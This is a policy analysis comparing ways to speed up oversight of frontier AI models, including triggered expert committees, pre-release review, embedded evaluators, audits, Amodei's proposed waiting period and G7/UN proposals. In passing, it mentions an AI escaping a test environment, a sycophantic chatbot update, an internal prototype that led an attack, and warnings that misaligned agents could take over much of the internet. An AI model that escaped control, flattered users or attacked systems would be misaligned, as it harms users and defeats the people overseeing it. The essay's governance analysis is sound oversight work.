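None of these outside monitors can stop a release. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra four days after AISI finished testing it. That may have been reasonable, since the public version has safeguards that AISI had switched off, but AISI could not have required a delay if it had disagreed.

Evidence can still influence people who do have power. When AISI published its results, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their defences immediately. The centre had reviewed the design of Zero Energy, so it did not need a committee to explain the results.

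The effect of METR's assessment is harder to judge. On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic declared in a stock-market filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. But Anthropic had already warned investors in the week of METR's report that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and it said it based its decision on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. METR may have hastened the declaration, but Anthropic decided when to make it and what would follow.

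## Ways to join committees to faster systems, or to slow releases

Outside evaluators can find a problem within days but cannot stop a release, and the committees that governments listen to may not meet for months. Governments can narrow this gap by getting findings to their experts sooner, or by making companies wait to release a model until somebody has checked it.

The table compares the main designs. The times for the first two are illustrative and come from the example worked out below.

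| Design | Who acts | Signal | Time | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered committee | Permanent analysts, then a few members on call | Data cross an agreed threshold | 5 days from alarm to oral advice | Analysts' salaries, members' time | Nobody counts the thing that goes wrong |
| Release-based review | Reviewers, before launch | A company gives notice of a release or major change | 3 weeks | Later launches, many reviewers | A harmful change does not count as major |
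| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders working inside a company | Anything they see | Days to months | Full-time experts, risk of leaks | They grow too close to the company |
| Annual audit | Independent auditors | The calendar | Up to a year, plus the audit | Fees and staff time | Findings arrive too late |
| Waiting period | The company, under a legal duty | It finishes training a much stronger model | 60 to 90 days | Slower research | Rivals do not wait |

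### A committee with triggers

In a triggered committee, permanent analysts watch incident reports, test results and figures on how people use AI. They agree with the committee beforehand which changes would be serious enough to act on. When such a change appears, the analysts check the data for errors and alert the few members whose turn it is to be on call. Those members give provisional advice within days, and the full committee confirms or changes it at its next meeting. The American vaccine committee had something similar in 2021, which is why it could meet a day after officials paused the Johnson & Johnson vaccine.

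The right threshold depends on the harm. One confirmed escape from a test environment would be enough, but gradual harms would need the sequential tests that vaccine monitors use. A threshold can also be based on capability, such as the first time a model completes AISI's hardest cyber range. With the EU panel's qualified alerts, by contrast, the experts alert the officials.

Every extra measure adds false alarms. Suppose analysts follow 20 measures for each flagship model, and each measure has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm before the next model replaces it. They would average one false alarm per model, or 13 so far in 2026. If their checks caught nine out of ten, the duty group would meet unnecessarily once or twice a year, which seems tolerable.

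Real alarms would take more of the members' time. Eight calls a year, each requiring five members for two days, would use half of the 160 spare working days in the earlier example of a 20-member committee.

The design also depends on data that analysts often can't get. The early signs of the July breach were in OpenAI's logs, which outside analysts couldn't have seen. At a UN Security Council meeting in September, Yoshua Bengio called for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for faster ways to classify incidents, and for secure channels for governments and critical infrastructure operators to share information about new threats. Either proposal would give analysts better information than press reports do.

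Officials may also be reluctant to call a meeting. The FDA decides when its advisers meet, and it now calls far fewer meetings than it used to. Analysts should therefore be able to call the duty group without asking permission from the department whose policy the group might criticize.

### Review tied to releases

A committee could also schedule its work around companies' launches instead of the calendar. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led standards body that would vet frontier models from across the industry before release and could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown (Constantin 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). The AI companies would pay for it, as Wall Street firms pay for FINRA, which polices them under government oversight.

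Such a body would need many reviewers. Six of the 13 flagship models released in 2026 came out within three weeks of the one before, so a single team taking three weeks per review would often have had two models to review at once. If five people spent 15 working days on each flagship, reviewing all 13 would take 975 person-days, about six times what the 20-member committee has to spare. Permanent staff would have to do most of the reviewing, while the committee chose the questions and settled disputed cases.

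Deciding which changes deserve a review is also hard. The GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT too agreeable did not come with a new model name, so a rule that covered only new models would have missed it. Reviewing every edit to a system prompt would be unworkable. A sensible compromise might list particular changes, such as a new tool that lets a model act outside the conversation, a weaker safeguard or a new reward signal in training. Including new reward signals would have caught the GPT-4o update. But companies would decide what to declare, and they could split a large change into several small ones.

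Some dangerous models are never released. The prototype that led the attack on Hugging Face, for example, was for internal use only. An outline for legislation that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published in November would require a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally (Parekh, 2026, in *AI*). Government testers or licensed outsiders could block internal training as well as releases. This would cover models that are never released, but it would create even more work for reviewers.

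### One fault on three schedules

Suppose a pharmacist notices, 42 days after release, that the chatbot update overstates the safe dose of a painkiller. The half-yearly committee in the earlier example takes another 168 days on average, so its advice arrives on day 210.

With a triggered committee, analysts see a cluster of complaints on day 14 and spend two days checking them. The duty group meets three days later and gives oral advice that day. With a release-based review, the company submits the update 28 days before launch, and reviewers find the fault after 14 days and finish after 21.

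| Step | Half-yearly committee | Triggered committee | Release-based review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody notices the fault | Day 42 | Day 14 | 14 days before launch |
| Experts meet | Day 154 | Day 19 | 7 days before launch |
| Advice reaches the regulator | Day 210 | Day 19 | 7 days before launch |

The triggered committee saves 191 days, 28 from faster detection and 163 from calling members at once and accepting oral advice. A committee with no analysts could still save those 163 days by changing its procedures, which would cost very little. Faster detection matters more when people are slow to notice a fault. If nobody spotted the wrong dose for 170 days, a duty group without analysts would give its advice on day 175.

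In the United States, the usual 15-day public notice period would delay the duty group's meeting from day 19 to day 31, unless the agency invoked an exception.

The release-based review does best in the table because it removes both delays, but only if the reviewers find the fault. If they miss it, the pharmacist still notices on day 42, and the case may have to wait for the next review. If the company makes a major release every 75 days, the average wait is 37.5 days and the review takes another 21, for a total advice delay of 58.5 days. That is only slightly shorter than the 63 days for a special meeting that produces written advice. A government that could afford both a release-based review and a duty group would benefit from combining them, since the duty group could deal with whatever the reviewers missed.

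Neither design makes the regulator act any faster once it has the advice.

### Evaluators inside companies

Reviewers who see only a finished model learn little about how the company made it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess the training process as well as the finished model. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. In September, Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors, and evaluators from METR have since begun work there.

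Embedded evaluators don't have to wait for a threshold or launch date, because they can ask about anything that looks odd. An evaluator at OpenAI in May 2026 might have noticed the activity that preceded the July breach. Publishing findings takes longer, however. METR's assessment of Anthropic took 78 days, and the public version left out much of the evidence.

The cost is small, but suitable people are scarce. Six METR employees have access to Anthropic's internal tools, and the same arrangement at OpenAI and Google would bring the total to 18.

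People who work in a company's offices every day may also come to share its views. American regulators had supervisors inside the largest banks before the 2008 financial crisis, so access does not guarantee that anyone will warn of a problem or that anyone will listen.

Access also doesn't give evaluators authority. *Who Can Say No?* (McKee, 2026) argues that a person controls a system only if they can spot trouble, object, halt the system and undo the decision, and stand to lose something by not acting. Embedded evaluators can only spot trouble and object. McKee would add a supervisor with the power to stop the system, and argues that this power counts only if somebody has used or tested it.

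In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) objects that the voluntary White House accord lets companies define the scope of their own oversight.

### Yearly audits

Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. It is the first American state to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

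An annual audit is a poor way to catch violations quickly. If a company stops following its safety plan on a random day, the next audit starts six months later on average. At the 2026 rate, the three largest companies would release about seven flagship models in that time.

Audits are more useful for verifying the company disclosures that the faster designs depend on. An auditor can check whether a company declared every major change and reported every incident, which a triggered committee or a release reviewer has to take on trust. Martin and Kelly (2026) likewise argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain the development of frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

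McKee also suggests that companies publish two figures, the time they take to build a model and the time anyone takes to check it. OpenAI releases its flagships a median of 75 days apart, while AISI published its confirmation of GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability 89 days after the model came out. On those figures, checking takes longer than building. An auditor could verify such figures every year, and readers could understand them without technical knowledge.

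### A wait before a new model builds the next

The most novel part of Amodei's November plan is what he calls a speed limit on using AI to build better AI (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). A company that trained a much stronger model would have to wait before using it in research to make later models more capable. He recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). A separate rule would block companies from training or deploying a model whose safety had not improved along with its capabilities.

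Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how powerful AI goes wrong. He believes researchers can learn a lot about this from today's models. In September, he also warned that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as badly misaligned as OpenAI's, but more capable, might be able to take over much of the internet.

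Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days for itself, as an experiment, during which it can still use the new model for safety and security work. That is long enough for some tests, since AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in four days, but too short for most kinds of outside scrutiny. A special meeting with written advice takes 63 days in the worked example, and METR needed 78 days for its assessment. Both would fit into a 90-day wait but not a 60-day one.

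The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate and wants companies to stop altogether. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that once AI begins improving itself, it would need six more generations to reach the level that worries him. Six waits of 14 days would add up to 84 days, and six waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to between 12 and 18 months. These totals are upper limits on the delay, because the previous model can keep helping with research while the new one waits.

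The wait would not in itself delay a public release, so it would do nothing about a chatbot that flatters its users or gets a dose wrong. But Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its safeguards against misuse, and it has delayed the start of its next model's main training by at least six weeks, to January. Amodei said the delay helped the company move staff to security and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. He did not attribute the delay to any incident.

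The delay also put Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. He wants a law because a company that waits alone may fall behind. He also wrote that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

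Enforcement would be difficult too. Outsiders can see when a company releases a model but not when its engineers start using it. A speed limit would therefore depend on embedded evaluators or something like them. Lawmakers would also have to define "much stronger", and a company could respond by training a series of models that each fell just below the threshold.

### Canada's technology stability board

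In September 2026 Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, spoke in favour of a global body for "technology stability", similar to the Financial Stability Board. His AI minister, Evan Solomon, then talked with the other G7 countries about a technology stability board that would evaluate AI models before their release, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026).

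The Financial Stability Board brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators, and makes recommendations that its members carry out at home. It does not approve a bank's products before customers can buy them, which is a problem for comparing it with a board that would test AI models before release. Such a board would need technical staff, access to unreleased models and strict deadlines. Solomon's description in September left all of this open, along with who would pay and whether the board could block a release.

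On 3 December, Solomon said that something needed to be set up very quickly (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*). Three flagship models had come out in the 72 days since his talks with the G7.

### The call by 20 countries

Canada also joined 19 other countries, including Finland, Germany, Norway, Ireland, South Africa and Turkey, in a statement at the UN General Assembly, which appears in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The countries warn of serious risks from the rapid development of frontier models and ask UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed", as quoted in BNN Bloomberg's *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026).

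The last of these resembles the triggered committee, but with governments instead of experts. The proposal does not specify which capabilities would trigger a meeting, who would measure them or how soon governments would have to meet. The word "explore" is also cautious, and the UN took 11 months just to settle the terms of its scientific panel.

Guterres made a similar appeal at a summit in Barbados on 23 November, according to allAfrica (2026). He asked governments to begin discussing a common framework for managing AI risks, with shared approaches to testing and independent evaluation of advanced models. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the framework.

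The United States is the main obstacle. On the day of the 20 countries' statement, President Trump told the General Assembly that his country rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. American companies build most of the models that such an institution would want to test, and without the American government's help it would have no easy way to make them cooperate. The American position has respectable reasons behind it, since an international body could leak commercial secrets or give rival governments a say over American research.

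Amodei notes that the US government has taken steps to set up an incident reporting hotline with China. A hotline is much less ambitious than a testing body, but it would let each government learn sooner of problems in the other's country.

Other countries could also act without Washington by setting conditions for access to their markets. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, argued at the Barbados summit that companies should have to accept the security principles in the Paris Call before they can sell in a market. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wants buyers to be able to cut off a model in an emergency. The EU could probably enforce such a condition, but companies might choose not to sell in a small country that imposed one.

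### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, applied the phrase to Amodei's November plan, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but asked why the industry should police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, asked everyone to slow down.

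The charge deserves to be taken seriously because a slowdown that applies equally to everyone helps whoever is ahead, and a company that helps write the definition of "much stronger" can choose one that suits its own models. Hassabis's standards body would have a similar weakness because it would depend on money from the companies it judged.

But the theory does not explain everything in the plan. The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so they would not directly burden start-ups. Anthropic has also accepted constraints that its rivals have not matched, although 14 days is short compared with the 60 to 90 that Amodei recommends for everyone. The best protection against capture would be for people outside the industry to set the thresholds and license the testers. An expert committee could do this well, because companies will know the thresholds for months and the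 committee need not rush to set them.

The proposals have met other resistance. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described their reception outside Anthropic as chilly. Altman and Hassabis supported the September essay, according to Parekh, but Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, disagreed. Nvidia sells the hardware that a slowdown would affect, so both sides have commercial interests.

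### What delay costs

Delay also harms people a better model would have helped. Amodei, who argues for slowing down, wrote that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI speeds up medical research as much as he expects, even a few months' delay could lead to many deaths. He opposes a complete halt partly because of these benefits.

The benefits lost by delaying a release are hard to weigh against a catastrophe that may never happen, and the suspension of the rotavirus vaccine shows that caution can do more harm than the danger it prevents. It also matters who loses those benefits. At the Barbados summit, Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said AI was in some ways moving "faster than the speed of safety", but also that it needed to spread faster in poorer countries. Delaying only research on future models would leave people free to use existing ones, so it would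 do less harm in this respect than delaying releases.

### What fast bodies can lose

A duty group is faster because it leaves out most of the committee. Five members of the UN's 40-member panel could come from at most about five countries, and Mottley complained that small states already get little say in the rules that affect them. Five people are also more likely than the full committee to all overlook the same thing. Critics faulted the UN panel's brief on the July breach for giving only one interpretation of a disputed event, even though a much larger group produced it. Much of the slow reports' authority comes from including people whom a fast group would have no time to consult.

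A committee can avoid some of these losses by rotating its duty group, so that no clique gives all the urgent advice, and by publishing any dissent along with the advice. It can also let provisional advice lapse after, say, 120 days unless the full committee confirms it, so that a hurried mistake does not become permanent. A committee that meets twice a year would then have to add meetings, because some advice would otherwise expire before the full committee could review it.
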